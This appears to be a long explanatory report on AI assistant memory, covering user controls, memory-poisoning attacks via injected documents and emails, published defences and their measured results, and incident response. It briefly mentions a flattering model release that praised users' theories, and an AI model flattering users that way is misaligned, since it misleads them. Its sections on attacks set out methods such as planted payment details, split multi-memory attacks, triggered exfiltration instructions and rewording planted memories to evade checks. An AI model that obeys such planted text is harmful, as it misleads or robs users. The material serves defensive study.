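Claude has the clearest pair of off switches. "Pause memory" keeps existing memories but stops Claude from using them or adding new ones. "Reset memory" permanently deletes all memories, including those from projects. If a user pauses memory in May and turns it back on in September, Claude won't add the conversations from those months, whereas ChatGPT may go back through any that are still in her history. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats directly, which a separate switch controls. If a user deletes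 a memory but keeps the original chat and leaves search on, Claude can still find the fact.

Claude is also the only one of the three whose instructions describe a default block on sensitive memories. Unless the user opts in, it doesn't save topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity, so it wouldn't store a memory about lithium. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. Google tells users that Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats to personalise answers when memory is on. Claude's default is inconvenient for people with a chronic illness, who may have to explain it in every chat or turn the setting on. But it is better for people who forget to change the setting, because repeating a diagnosis is less harmful than having it appear in an email to a manager.

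Ubergizmo's *Stop Google Gemini From Remembering Everything* (2026) reports that turning off Gemini's memory doesn't erase what it has already learned. Gemini added a summary page showing what it remembers in November 2026. According to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026), users must officially be adults in the United States with a paid plan, use English, and have both memory and saved history on, though Keverenge also found the summary working in a browser on a free account abroad. Under the official conditions, a user who turns memory off also loses the page that would show what Gemini has kept.

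Ellis (2026) writes in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that a Gemini user who wants to remove everything has to turn memory off, delete the chats and turn off saved history. Ellis also tried removing a single fact, that she has two cats. Afterwards Gemini couldn't tell her how many cats she had, but it had retained the fact that she had changed something about cats in her memory summary. That is harmless with cats, but a record that a user had removed something about lithium would reveal much of what the user wanted to hide.

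Google warns that turning off saved history, a setting it has called "Keep Activity", also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Maps, Photos and several other services. Many people will leave it on for that reason. Deleting every chat doesn't remove those that human reviewers have already seen, because Google separates them from the account and keeps them for up to three years. Deleting an email from a connected Gmail account may take days to affect Gemini's answers.

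Turning off saved memories in Copilot doesn't stop Microsoft from using chats to personalise its other services or advertising. The "One shared experience" switch controls whether chats can shape what Bing, Edge and MSN show users, and another switch controls personalised advertising, which may draw on chat history and saved memories. Microsoft gives firmer deadlines for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version many employers provide. Microsoft says that Copilot's record of a fact from chat history disappears within seven days if the user deletes every chat containing it, and that all such details disappear after 30 days if the user turns off the chat history control. Users have to delete saved memories separately there too.

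### Mistakes in the guides

People who write instructions for these controls get them wrong, which suggests that ordinary users do too. The British consumer organisation Which? tells readers that memory is disabled in a ChatGPT temporary chat. A temporary chat doesn't save new memories, but it can still use old ones if it is personalised. A reader who relied on this advice while sharing her screen could see ChatGPT mention a fact she was trying to keep out of the conversation.

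Ubergizmo confuses two of Gemini's settings. It tells readers that once they turn memory off, Google will stop saving their chats permanently and will delete temporary logs after 72 hours. Those are effects of turning off saved history, and Google had announced the longer retention period the day before the article appeared. Reports also disagree about whether history is on by default. McNeal writes that it is off unless the user turns it on, while Google's instructions for Keep Activity describe it as on by default for adults.

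These errors show how an ordinary mistake could happen. Someone who follows only Ubergizmo's first instruction will have turned off Gemini's memory, but if saved history is still on, Google will by default keep each new chat for 18 months. The errors don't measure how many users misunderstand the controls. A better test of that would give people an account with the lithium fact in all five places, ask them to remove it, and compare the copies they think are left with the copies that actually are.

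## Which defences keep bad memories from being stored or used?

Turning memory off or deleting entries helps only people who already suspect a problem. The man whose assistant recommends a joint supplement because of a planted note has no reason to open his settings. To protect him, a defence has to run in every conversation without his help. It could catch the hidden text before the assistant reads it, block the note when the assistant tries to save it, or stop the note from influencing advice three weeks later.

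### Scanning documents for hidden instructions

A scanner can read each document before the assistant does and remove hostile instructions. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five small open models as scanners, using documents that each hid one of 20 kinds of instruction. The best, Google's Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the doctored documents and located the instruction in 95.5% to 98.5% of them. None of the five flagged a clean document. When the scanner locates the instruction, the software can remove that passage and keep the rest. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B detected about as many attacks (94% to 97%) but located only 64% to 75%, so the user would often have to give up the whole document.

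Real attackers would try to write instructions that evade the scanner, but nobody in that test did. *A Survey on the Security of Long-Term Memory in LLM Agents* (Lin, Li and Chen, 2026) cites a joint evaluation by several AI laboratories of 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, they beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

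A scanner also can't detect a false address in the earlier example of a polite email about a colleague's new address, because the email reads the same whether the address belongs to the colleague or to a thief. The software would have to check the claim against a source outside the email, such as a staff directory.

### Telling the model what not to save

A simpler defence is to warn the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions. The "plain rules" are a few lines at the end of the system prompt that tell the model to distrust instructions in files and not to update memory because of them unless the user confirms. The "optimised rules" came from an automated search that rewrote those lines many times, using a language model to analyse each failure and propose a fix. The "markers" label where an untrusted document begins and ends and add a reminder after it. The fourth version combines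 the plain rules with the markers.

The researchers then searched for new attacks with each defence switched on. Against the markers, the search found attacks that imitated the labels, which made it hard for the model to detect where the untrusted text ended. The table shows how often the original and adapted attacks got a false personal fact into memory.

| Model | No defence | Plain rules | Optimised rules | Markers | Rules and markers |
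|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% / 93.2% | 0.0% / 2.6% | 69.6% / 84.0% | 16.0% / 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% / 90.4% | 1.2% / 15.2% | 4.6% / 4.8% | 1.8% / 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% / 6.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% / 98.8% | 6.2% / 64.6% | 4.8% / 3.2% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
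| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% / 96.6% | 0.4% / 25.2% | 78.8% / 67.4% | 68.2% / 56.4% |

(For DeepSeek's 25.2%, the paper's main text gives 21.8%.)

The same few lines of text stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on GPT-5.5. No defence in the table is safe for all six models, so a provider can't copy one that worked for a competitor without testing it again. The optimised rules look excellent against the original attack, but with Kimi the adapted attack got past them about ten times as often. The adapted attack is weaker than it could be, because the researchers tuned it on a stand-in model, GLM-4.7-Flash. In several of the table's cells it did worse than the original. Someone who tuned it directly against DeepSeek would probably do better.

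These results also apply only to assistants in which the model writes its own memories. If a separate manager or background process writes them, a warning to the chat model may never reach the software that decides what to keep.

To see whether the rules blocked wanted memories, the researchers made 840 direct requests such as "Please remember this about me". The models saved something in all but one case, and the saved text matched the request 95.1% of the time. Most mismatches occurred because the models shortened what the user had said. The test had no comparison without the rules, so some or all of these errors might have happened anyway. None of the requests came with a document, so the test doesn't show how often the rules would interfere when a user wants something from a file remembered, such as a patient who uploads a discharge letter and asks the assistant to remember her new medication.

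Another drawback of the optimised rules is that they tell the model not to mention the hidden instruction. This keeps the answer tidy but removes the warning that Claude often gave in earlier tests.

### Matching the write to the request

In June 2026, Microsoft said it uses two checks to protect memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Classifiers first inspect content and remove malicious input before anything reaches memory. A second check, called Task Adherence, then compares every explicit memory write with what the user was trying to do. There would be a mismatch if, for example, someone asked for a summary of a supplier's brochure and the assistant tried to save "prefers this supplier". An administrator can also control personalisation for all of an organisation's accounts.

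This is the company's own description of its product, and it gives no figures for attacks stopped or useful memories blocked. It also leaves two gaps. The "Summarize with AI" links from an earlier section put the words of the company behind the link into the user's request, so a memory write that obeys them may look faithful to that request. A fact that Copilot infers from old chats is hard to compare with a request, because the user may never have made one.

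### Harm that no single memory shows

Checks on what gets stored in memory usually judge one memory at a time. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built 1,227 cases to find out what these checks miss, and sorted the cases into three levels.

In a direct attack, a single memory is harmful by itself, such as a false statement that a company now releases its software through a new address, which the attacker owns. A combined attack spreads the harm over several conversations. For example, one memory says that the company has two systems for releasing software, another says that the newer system is faster, and a third gives the newer system's address. An engineer might want an assistant to remember any of these, but harm occurs when the assistant retrieves them together and picks the faster system. A triggered attack takes effect during a particular task, such as an instruction to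 send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address when the assistant handles that report.

The researchers ran the cases on ten models and counted how often the answer matched the attacker's aim.

| Defence | Direct | Combined | Triggered | Correct answers with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Consistency check on each write | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
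| Language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Source reliability weighed at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |
| Filter for unusual wording | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |

The consistency check removed about 89% of the successful direct attacks but only 56% of the combined ones. To find out why, the researchers deleted memories from what the model had retrieved and measured how far the answer changed. For two memories, they calculated

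Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes from deleting each memory alone and Δ₁₂ is the change from deleting both. Suppose 1 means a complete change of answer. If the attack needs both memories, deleting either one defeats it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each memory pushes the answer halfway by itself, Ω = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The average for combined attacks was 0.176, which means that some of the harm came from the memories acting together. No check can measure that when the first memory arrives, because the second may not exist yet.

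Combined attacks work only if the software retrieves all the pieces at once. Under the write-time defences, 38.6% of these attacks failed because at least one piece was missing. When the software retrieved all the pieces together, the attacks changed the answer 83.6% of the time.

Gao and colleagues argue that triggered attacks escape write-time checks for the same structural reason as combined attacks, but their example is less convincing here. A standing instruction to copy financial reports to a stranger looks suspicious on first reading, and the language-model judge stopped more triggered attacks than combined ones. A better judge might catch many of the triggered attacks that this one missed. It would help less against combined attacks, because each sentence in them is harmless on its own.

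Most of these defences reduce ordinary accuracy by less than two percentage points. But the filter for unusual wording cut correct answers by a third and barely reduced the attacks. The test cases were fixed in advance, so the low figures in the table apply to attackers who don't adapt to the defence.

### Labels, walls and expiry dates

Researchers have paid much less attention to how memories are stored than to how they are written or retrieved. Of about 70 works that Lin and colleagues counted in April 2026, roughly 55% concerned writing or retrieval. About 5%, or three or four papers, concerned storage, and a similar share concerned forgetting and rollback. Although many papers study attacks on writing, none of the memory systems Lin and colleagues examined properly validated what it was about to store.

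A provenance label could record that the supplement note came from a web page, not the user. The software could then show the source or give the note less weight. But labels are easily lost when a background process condenses several memories into one. If it merges the planted note with the man's real remarks about his knee, the new sentence has two origins. Marking that sentence as untrusted is the safe choice, but after a few years of merging, most of the profile could be marked untrusted.

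Separating users' memories works well to stop an assistant from showing one person's memories to another. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which any one of three measures prevented this: separate stores, a filter by owner, or an ownership check on whatever the software retrieved. Microsoft argues that ordinary software should enforce such boundaries, because a model may not follow an instruction to respect them. Separating memories by purpose, as project-only memory does, limits how far a bad memory can spread. It does little for the man with the sore knee, since a note about supplements does harm within the health project itself.

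An expiry date limits how long a planted memory stays in use. In the earlier invented example, each related conversation had a 20% chance of going wrong. With one such conversation a month, the chance of at least one failure is about 89% after ten months. If the note expired after three months, the chance would be about 49%. Expiry would also have removed the outdated trip to Singapore. But it would delete a penicillin allergy too unless someone marked the allergy as permanent, and an attacker could try to get a planted memory marked the same way. Gao and colleagues leave memories that fade with time to future work, so the evidence for this benefit is still only a calculation.

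### Trusting a memory less when it comes back

Memory that was safe to save can go out of date or turn out to be false, so Microsoft's design principles call for checking it again at retrieval. Checking relevance helps keep a user's divorce out of an answer about hiking boots, but it does little against attackers, who want their planted memories to be relevant. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model reword each planted memory to bring it closer in meaning to questions the victim was likely to ask, while a second model checked that the rewording had not changed what the memory said. An attacker can do this without access to the memory store but has to guess what the victim will ask.

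Weighing the reliability of sources is more promising for combined attacks. In the MemPoison tests, it cut their success rate from 51.7% to 17.0%, probably because a combined attack fails if it loses one piece. It had little effect on the other attacks. It can also exclude accurate information, since an airline's email about a changed departure time comes from outside, just as a thief's email does. Lin and colleagues report a study in which stronger penalties for untrusted sources restored accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

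The last chance to stop a bad memory comes just before the assistant acts. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) warns that memory can become "silently authoritative", so that the assistant later treats a passing remark as established fact. It proposes that the model should only suggest actions, while separate software authorises them. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need the user's confirmation, and high-risk ones independent verification. Under this rule, the assistant could put a remembered address in a draft email, but could not send a contract there based on that memory alone.

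The paper argues for the rule but doesn't test it. The rule's advantage is that it still works if a bad memory has got past every earlier check. It doesn't help with advice, however, because the assistant needs nobody's permission to write text, such as a recommendation to take a supplement.

### What a proof can guarantee

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of rule into a working design with mathematical guarantees. The agent that plans and acts sees only a placeholder for each untrusted memory, while a second model with no tools searches the actual text. Before a value is released from behind its placeholder, a person or a language model must approve it at a gate that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

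The researchers proved two theorems about this design and checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The first, Action Integrity, covers tools that the system classifies as sensitive, such as one that sends email. Under any attack, every value that reaches such a tool is either exactly what the user typed or something the user approved, character for character, for that tool.

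The second, Reasoning Integrity, covers the agent's behaviour more broadly:

DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are two runs that start from the same state, with the same typed input and the same random choices, but their untrusted memories can differ in any way. DT is everything the gate displays and the decisions made there, and Beh is everything the agent does, including its replies. If the gate shows the same things in both runs, the agent behaves identically. A hidden memory therefore can't influence even a recommendation unless some sign of it appears at the gate.

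Both theorems assume that the software labels each item's source correctly, never alters stored items and displays them faithfully. They also assume that typed input and approved values are trustworthy. The Lean proof covers one user's memory. PerMIT also lets a community share approvals, and the guarantees for shared approvals depend on assumptions about how often reviewers catch a bad entry.

The proof does not cover mistaken approvals, which could happen with the email about a colleague's new address. When the agent tries to send a document there, the gate displays the address and the email it came from. If the user is busy and clicks "approve", the document goes to the thief. Action Integrity still holds, because the theorem covers whether the user authorised the action, not whether the email was true. The approval applies to that address and that tool, with no limit on time or purpose,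 so the agent can send next month's payroll file to the same place without asking again.

The gate's effectiveness therefore depends largely on how often it interrupts users. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that human review can become a formality when reviewers lack the time or evidence to do it properly. In a simulated community of 120 people, sharing approvals reduced the number each person had to give by an average of 2.36, or 38%. No one has yet measured how carefully real users read the remaining requests.

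### What safety costs in usefulness

Jiang and colleagues compared PerMIT with other defences against the Trojan Hippo attack, in which one email plants an instruction that later makes the assistant leak private data. Usefulness here is the average score over seven abilities. The first four rows show results for memory stored as a searchable record of past chats.

| Setup | GPT-5.4: usefulness | GPT-5.4: attacks that worked | Kimi K2.5: usefulness | Kimi K2.5: attacks that worked |
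|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99% | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| No untrusted tools | 67% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| A-MemGuard, which compares memories for disagreement | 84% | 25% | 66% | 70% |
| LLM-Auditor | 92% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| PerMIT, gate approves everything | 89% | 0% | 91% | 10% |
| PerMIT, gate always decides correctly | 89% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
| PerMIT, the same model runs the gate | 83% | 0% | 91% | 0% |
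| PerMIT, small Qwen model runs the gate | 84% | 0% | 71% | 0% |

Removing untrusted tools stopped the attacks on these two models by taking away functions that ordinary tasks need. At least one of the seven abilities fell to zero.

With Kimi, usefulness was higher under PerMIT than with no defence, probably because PerMIT searches memory differently from the other setups. Blocking attacks can't explain the gain, since usefulness was measured on ordinary tasks. The fairer comparison is within PerMIT, between a gate that always decides correctly and one run by a model. Mistaken gate decisions lowered GPT-5.4's score by five or six points. They didn't lower Kimi's score when Kimi ran its own gate, but they lowered it by 20 points when the small Qwen model ran the gate.

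LLM-Auditor has no theorem behind it but did about as well as PerMIT on these two models, although 5% of attacks still got through with a third model, GLM-5. The zeros also need some caution, because every attack rate in the study is a multiple of 5%, which suggests around 20 attempts per setup. A defence that fails one time in ten would still score zero in 20 attempts about 12% of the time. The researchers also did not search for attacks designed to fool the models at the gate, where an attacker would now concentrate because the theorems leave few other ways in.

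## How can memory be restricted during an incident?

Even a good defence sometimes fails. For example, a busy user might approve a thief's address, which the assistant then stores as something she confirmed. Containment means limiting the harm before anyone has fixed the cause. For memory, this involves deciding what the assistant may still save, what it may still use and what to remove, while people keep relying on it.

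### Three kinds of incident

A memory incident occurs when information in a memory store harms someone or is about to. It can start with a planted memory, such as a thief's bank account recorded as a supplier's new one. It can be an exposure, in which a fault shows one user's stored data to another. The assistant can also behave harmfully because of what it has stored, even if the information is accurate, for example by repeatedly returning to a user's delusion.

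Deletion works best against planted memories because it removes the cause. It helps much less after an exposure, since the other person may already have seen the data and the fault will expose whatever the user saves next. In the delusion case, deletion could make things worse, because the same store may hold the user's diagnosis and his own early doubts, which a careful model could use to help him.

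### Detecting the incident

The first sign of an incident is often a consequence, such as a supplier phoning about an unpaid invoice. Tracing the cause requires a record of what changed in memory and when. Microsoft 365 Copilot writes this record to the customer's audit logs, and security staff can search it in Microsoft Defender and Sentinel using the MemoryUpdated field. An analyst could, for instance, set an alert for when forty employees' assistants update their memories soon after the same email arrives.

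Microsoft wants these records to link the content Copilot read to what it saved and how that influenced later conversations. For now, it says the audit events show when memory changes. An analyst who learns that a memory changed at 10:14 may still have to work out why from other records, such as the emails Copilot processed that morning.

Some bad memories look ordinary even to a human reader. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a supplier's PDF in which an attacker has put a temporary payment procedure, valid until 30 June. The assistant reads the PDF on 30 May and saves the procedure without its end date. On 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. A search for suspicious wording would find nothing, because the saved text is otherwise a normal payment instruction.

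### Stopping writes and stopping reads

Stopping writes protects people who haven't yet encountered the hostile document. It also keeps a background process from rewriting the store while responders are examining it. But the assistant still uses every existing memory. In the invented example from an earlier section, 600 people had a poisoned store, and each related conversation had a 20% chance of producing a bad answer. If the provider stopped all writes, about 120 of those people would still get a bad answer in their next related conversation.

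Stopping reads protects those 600 people before anyone knows which memory is false. But it doesn't clear a memory from a chat that is already open, because the text is already in the context window, so responders also need to end open chats and pause any agent that is partway through a task.

Providers also have to block the process that writes memories from reading them. In the equation M′ = M ∪ W(U, M), this writer, W, uses the old memories, M, to produce new ones. If the provider blocks retrieval only when the assistant answers a question, a background process can keep building new summaries from the false memory. This is a good reason to stop writes and reads together.

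Off switches can be slow. According to TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch*, Google's documentation says that when an administrator cuts Gemini off from a data source, the change can take up to 48 hours to take full effect. Features that were switched off can also become available again by mistake. OpenAI's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* describes a failure on 2 October 2025, when a mistaken permissions update disrupted features across its Enterprise and Edu workspaces and, for a time, made ChatGPT Record available in some workspaces that had disabled it. OpenAI deployed a correction at 14:11, but old settings remained in caches, and full recovery took until 18:19. Responders should therefore test the switch, for instance by using an affected account to ask the assistant a question that it can answer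 only from memory.

A provider can also block only the most dangerous reads. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested a rule that stops a memory from an outside document from starting an action, such as a payment, until the user confirms it. Six models each worked through five simulations of 60 office sessions, with 30 planted items per simulation. Without any defence, the models later acted wrongly on 2% to 93% of the planted items, depending on the model. With the rule, no planted items succeeded on five of the models. About 5% succeeded on the sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, because the simulated user approved one in ten bad confirmation requests.

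The rule disrupts normal use far less than losing all memory does. With no attacker present, the assistants completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% before. The planted texts were simple and the user always knew the right answer, so real results would probably be worse on both counts. The rule also works only if the software has recorded where each memory came from, so a provider that kept no such record can't apply it to old memories once an incident has begun.

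### Why changing the model back doesn't help

When a new model behaves badly, its provider can return to the previous one, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after releasing a flattering version of GPT-4o. Doing so does not delete saved memories. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* describes memory as an additional module that supplies past interactions to the model. If the flattering model praised a user's theory and the software saved "the user has made a breakthrough in physics", the older model would still receive that note once it was restored.

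*MMLA* (2026) proposes a design that stores two states separately, and proves from its stated assumptions that rolling back one leaves the other unchanged. It therefore rejects any instruction to roll back "the system" that doesn't specify which state. Ordinary incident plans would benefit from the same rule, because a manager who hears "we've rolled it back" may assume that the memories are clean.

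### Preserving evidence before deleting

Wiping the memory store is the quickest way to remove a false memory, but it also destroys the evidence. For example, a firm might wipe the memory of one employee's assistant, then learn a few hours later that the email that planted the false memory also reached sixty of her colleagues. The firm could no longer look up how the memory was worded, when the assistant saved it or what the assistant did as a result, so it wouldn't know what to search for in the other sixty accounts.

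*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change through use, recommends quarantining a suspect item and recording its lineage before anyone deletes the item. Quarantine here means moving the item where investigators can read it but the assistant can't retrieve it. Lineage means the chain from the original source to everything the software later built from it.

OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business version)* warns that deleted data cannot be recovered. OpenAI may keep logs for up to 30 days, but a customer would be unwise to rely on them for its own investigation.

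The copy creates a privacy risk of its own, especially after an exposure, because it puts the users' private information in one more place. Responders need to limit who can open it and set a date for destroying it.

### Finding memories derived from the false one

By the time anyone finds a false memory, the assistant may have used it to write others. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes deletion as a cascade, because the same fact may exist in raw logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and shared copies. Deleting only the first record leaves the others available for retrieval.

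Motwani measured how much recording the source of each memory helps to remove planted items. At the end of each simulation, the software withdrew every document that had carried a planted item, along with any memory it could trace to that document. When the memories had no recorded source, between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the models had saved remained, depending on the model. Newer values had already overwritten the rest. When the software had recorded sources, none of the saved planted items remained.

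*MemTX* (2026) proposes a repair that treats each kind of derived record differently. The software revokes a false belief, quarantines the summaries and profiles built on it, and rebuilds them from the remaining sources. If the assistant has acted on the belief, the software arranges to reverse the action where possible and otherwise logs it as irreversible. The design fixes in advance which tools count as reversible, so it can't account for a refund that stops being reversible once the payment settles.

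All of this relies on the software having recorded what each item was derived from, and background synthesis can lose that record. Without it, investigators have to guess. *MemAudit* (2026) starts from a harmful action, estimates which memories caused it and looks for memories that don't fit with the others. The method can remove useful memories by mistake, and it may miss an attack that has filled the store with planted items.

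Private facts are even harder to remove than false ones, because other memories may imply them. If a user deletes "takes lithium", the assistant might still have notes about regular blood tests and appointments with a psychiatrist. *MemCut* (2026) tested this with 456 facts by deleting the passages where a user had stated each fact outright and the records derived from them. The assistants' success at answering questions about the facts fell by 12 to 50 percentage points, but a model given the surviving related records directly could still recover 85% to 99% of the facts. A wider clean-up that searched for related records left 48% to 86% recoverable.

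*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tested models on artificial secrets made of several parts. Once one part was missing, no model in the tested cases could reconstruct the whole secret, although the remaining parts were still exposed. When real secrets are written in ordinary language, however, a reader can often guess the missing part.

### A false memory found on day 20

The example of a bookkeeper's AI assistant shows how the options differ. On day 1, the bookkeeper tells the assistant that a paper supplier's account number ends in 41. On day 3, the assistant reads a thief's email and saves a false memory that the number now ends in 87. On day 8, the bookkeeper tells it that any payment over £5,000 needs the director's approval. On day 10, a background process writes a summary saying that the firm pays the supplier monthly, to the account ending in 87. On day 15, the assistant pays £3,000 into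 that account and saves a note of the payment. On day 20, the real supplier phones to ask for its money.

| Action on day 20 | What it removes | What the assistant can still use | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop writes | Nothing | Everything, including the false account | New memories while the stop lasts |
| Stop reads | Nothing | No memories | The help of all its memories while the stop lasts |
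| Delete the day-3 memory | The false memory | The summary and the payment note, which both contain the false account | Almost nothing |
| Delete it and everything derived from it | The false memory, the summary and the note | The true account and the approval rule | The payment schedule, until the software rebuilds the summary |
| Roll back to day 2 | Everything saved from day 3 onwards | The true account | The approval rule and every other true memory from those 18 days |
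| Full wipe | Everything | No memories | Every true memory, and the evidence unless someone copied it |

Deleting only the day-3 memory would leave the summary in place, so the assistant could retrieve it the next month and pay the thief again. Anyone who checked the list of saved memories would think the deletion had worked.

Rolling back to day 2 has the advantage of removing the summary and the note even if nobody knows they exist. But the investigator has to choose the right date. An investigator who found the summary first might conclude that the trouble began on day 10 and restore the store to day 9, which would keep the original false memory. Rolling back to day 2 also removes the approval rule, so the assistant might pay the next £8,000 invoice without asking the director.

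The proportion of memories lost in a rollback depends on the age of the store. If the assistant had saved two useful memories a day for its first 20 days, going back to day 2 would lose 36 of the 40, almost as many as a full wipe. For someone with three years of memories, the same 18-day rollback would lose only the last 18 days.

None of these actions removes the thief's email from the inbox or recovers the £3,000. If the assistant rereads the email after the repair, it may save the same false memory again. The best course is to stop writes and reads, copy the store, delete the false memory and everything derived from it, and remove the email. The software can then rebuild the summary from what is left. If it kept no record of what each memory was derived from, the firm could instead roll back to day 2 and restore the approval rule by hand from the copy.

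*ChronoMem* (2026) describes software built for this kind of rollback. The software adds each memory write to a log that it never overwrites and saves snapshots of the whole memory at particular versions. A user asks in ordinary language to undo something, and the software selects the version to restore. Keeping snapshots takes more storage but avoids replaying the entire log.

### How well repairs work

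Deleting a poisoned memory usually removes its effect on answers, but responders have to find it first. When Gao and colleagues deleted the exact item they had planted and asked the question again, more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean.

Chen and colleagues planted harmful memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then asked each agent to repair its own memory without telling it which item was bad. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the bad memory in 86.3% of poisoned cases, but they kept all the good memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Most failed repairs therefore removed or neutralised the bad memory but did not keep all the good ones.

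Success also depended heavily on the software around the model. With the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, the agent software OpenClaw repaired 93% of cases properly, while its rival Hermes repaired 24% with the same memory system and model. Chen and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. A provider therefore has to test repair on its own product before an incident.

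*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory software, compares seven recovery procedures with a single score:

RC = [2 × ER × UR ÷ (ER + UR)] × RR

ER is the share of planted items the procedure removes, UR is the share of useful memory it keeps, and RR measures how well the repaired store resists the poison coming back. The part in square brackets is the harmonic mean of ER and UR, which is low if either is low. Wiping the store gives ER = 1 but UR = 0, and doing nothing gives ER = 0, so both score zero.

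Deleting everything from an untrusted source scored highest, at 0.64. Searching for suspicious content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing, because the planted memories were plausible statements. No automatic method short of a wipe could remove a harmful instruction inside a legitimate memory from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction meant deleting the whole memory. The software holds such memories for a person to review. The author built both the format and the benchmark, and the test used only 30 planted entries, so the ranking is more informative than the exact scores.

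### Notifying users and switching memory back on

A notice that reads only "we fixed a memory problem" doesn't give users enough information to undo the problem's effects. The bookkeeper needs to know what the false memory contained, when the assistant saved it and which payments it may have affected, so she can call the bank. The next section covers when the law requires such a notice.

Before restoring reads, responders should confirm that the bad record is gone and, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues, test whether the deleted information can still influence the agent. For the bookkeeper, that means using several different wordings to ask the assistant to draft a payment to the paper supplier, and checking the account number each time.

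It makes sense to restore reads for a small group first, then for everyone, and to restart background synthesis last. Synthesis can reread old chats and emails, so if it restarts before someone has removed the source of a false memory, it may recreate that memory in a newly cleaned account.

### How many people to cut off

Responders can restrict a single memory, all of one user's memories, those of every account in an organisation, or those of all users. A later section covers who should have the power to order each restriction.

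| Scope | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One item and its derivatives | Responders know which memory is false | Copies that nobody has found stay in use |
| One user | An attacker has targeted one person, or memory is feeding one person's crisis | That person loses all context, and unfinished agent tasks may fail |
| One organisation | A hostile document has circulated among its staff | Every employee loses memory, including those who never opened the document |
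| Everyone | A fault is exposing data between accounts and nobody knows how far | All users lose memory to protect what may be a small number |

In a ChatGPT Business workspace, the owner can already turn memory off for all members. That would disrupt projects that have run for months, because staff would have to explain the background again in every chat. Turning memory off can do more damage when agents rely on it. For example, an agent that has been arranging a conference for three days could book the venue twice because it can no longer retrieve its note of the first booking.

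The loss of safety information is easier to overlook. An assistant that stops reading its memory may suggest a peanut sauce to someone whose allergy it had stored, or weight-loss tips to someone who had asked it never to discuss dieting because of an eating disorder. An agent may keep working without a standing rule against sending client files outside the firm. Pausing agents while their memory is off is safer than letting them continue with fewer restrictions than their users think they have. OpenAI still makes limited use of past conversations for safety when a user turns memory off, but a provider shutting down a faulty system might have to stop that use as well.

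A shutdown can also leave a backlog. TechTarget describes a large broker-dealer whose new language software flagged millions of emails, far more than its staff could review. The company shut the system down but still had to review the flagged emails in case some contained real violations.

The widest restriction is to stop memory reads for every user, and nearly everyone it affects has nothing wrong with their stored memories. If 9,000 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users had a poisoned store (an invented figure), this would take memory away from about 100,000 people for each person it protected. That is hard to justify if the poisoned memory is a false brand preference, but much easier if a fault is showing users strangers' medical details, because any user's details could be exposed next.

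### Version history and Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT has offered individual users a form of rollback. *Memory FAQ*, a copy of an older OpenAI help page, says that users can open their saved-memory history and restore an earlier version by date. OpenAI's current page lists version history as a control that some plans and platforms may include, but does not explain it, and lists no such control for the newer memory summary. Restoring an earlier version of saved memories leaves the original chats and files in place.

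A worried user may turn instead to Lockdown Mode, because its name suggests that it shuts down everything risky. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for a small group of security-conscious customers, and Neowin's *OpenAI is now rolling out Lockdown Mode to more ChatGPT users* reports that it was later extended to all personal accounts. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, disables agent mode and the deep research tool, and stops ChatGPT from downloading files. For personal accounts, it also blocks actions in connected apps and live access to outside services when these conflict with its protections.

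OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the ChatGPT setting of that name "does not change memory", file uploads or the sharing of conversations. The setting is meant to stop private data from leaving ChatGPT after a prompt injection. It would therefore make it harder for a thief to use a planted memory to steal someone's tax details, but the memory would remain stored and could still distort answers. ChatGPT would still recommend the same supplement to the man with the sore knee, and a hostile file that he uploaded in Lockdown Mode could presumably plant another memory.

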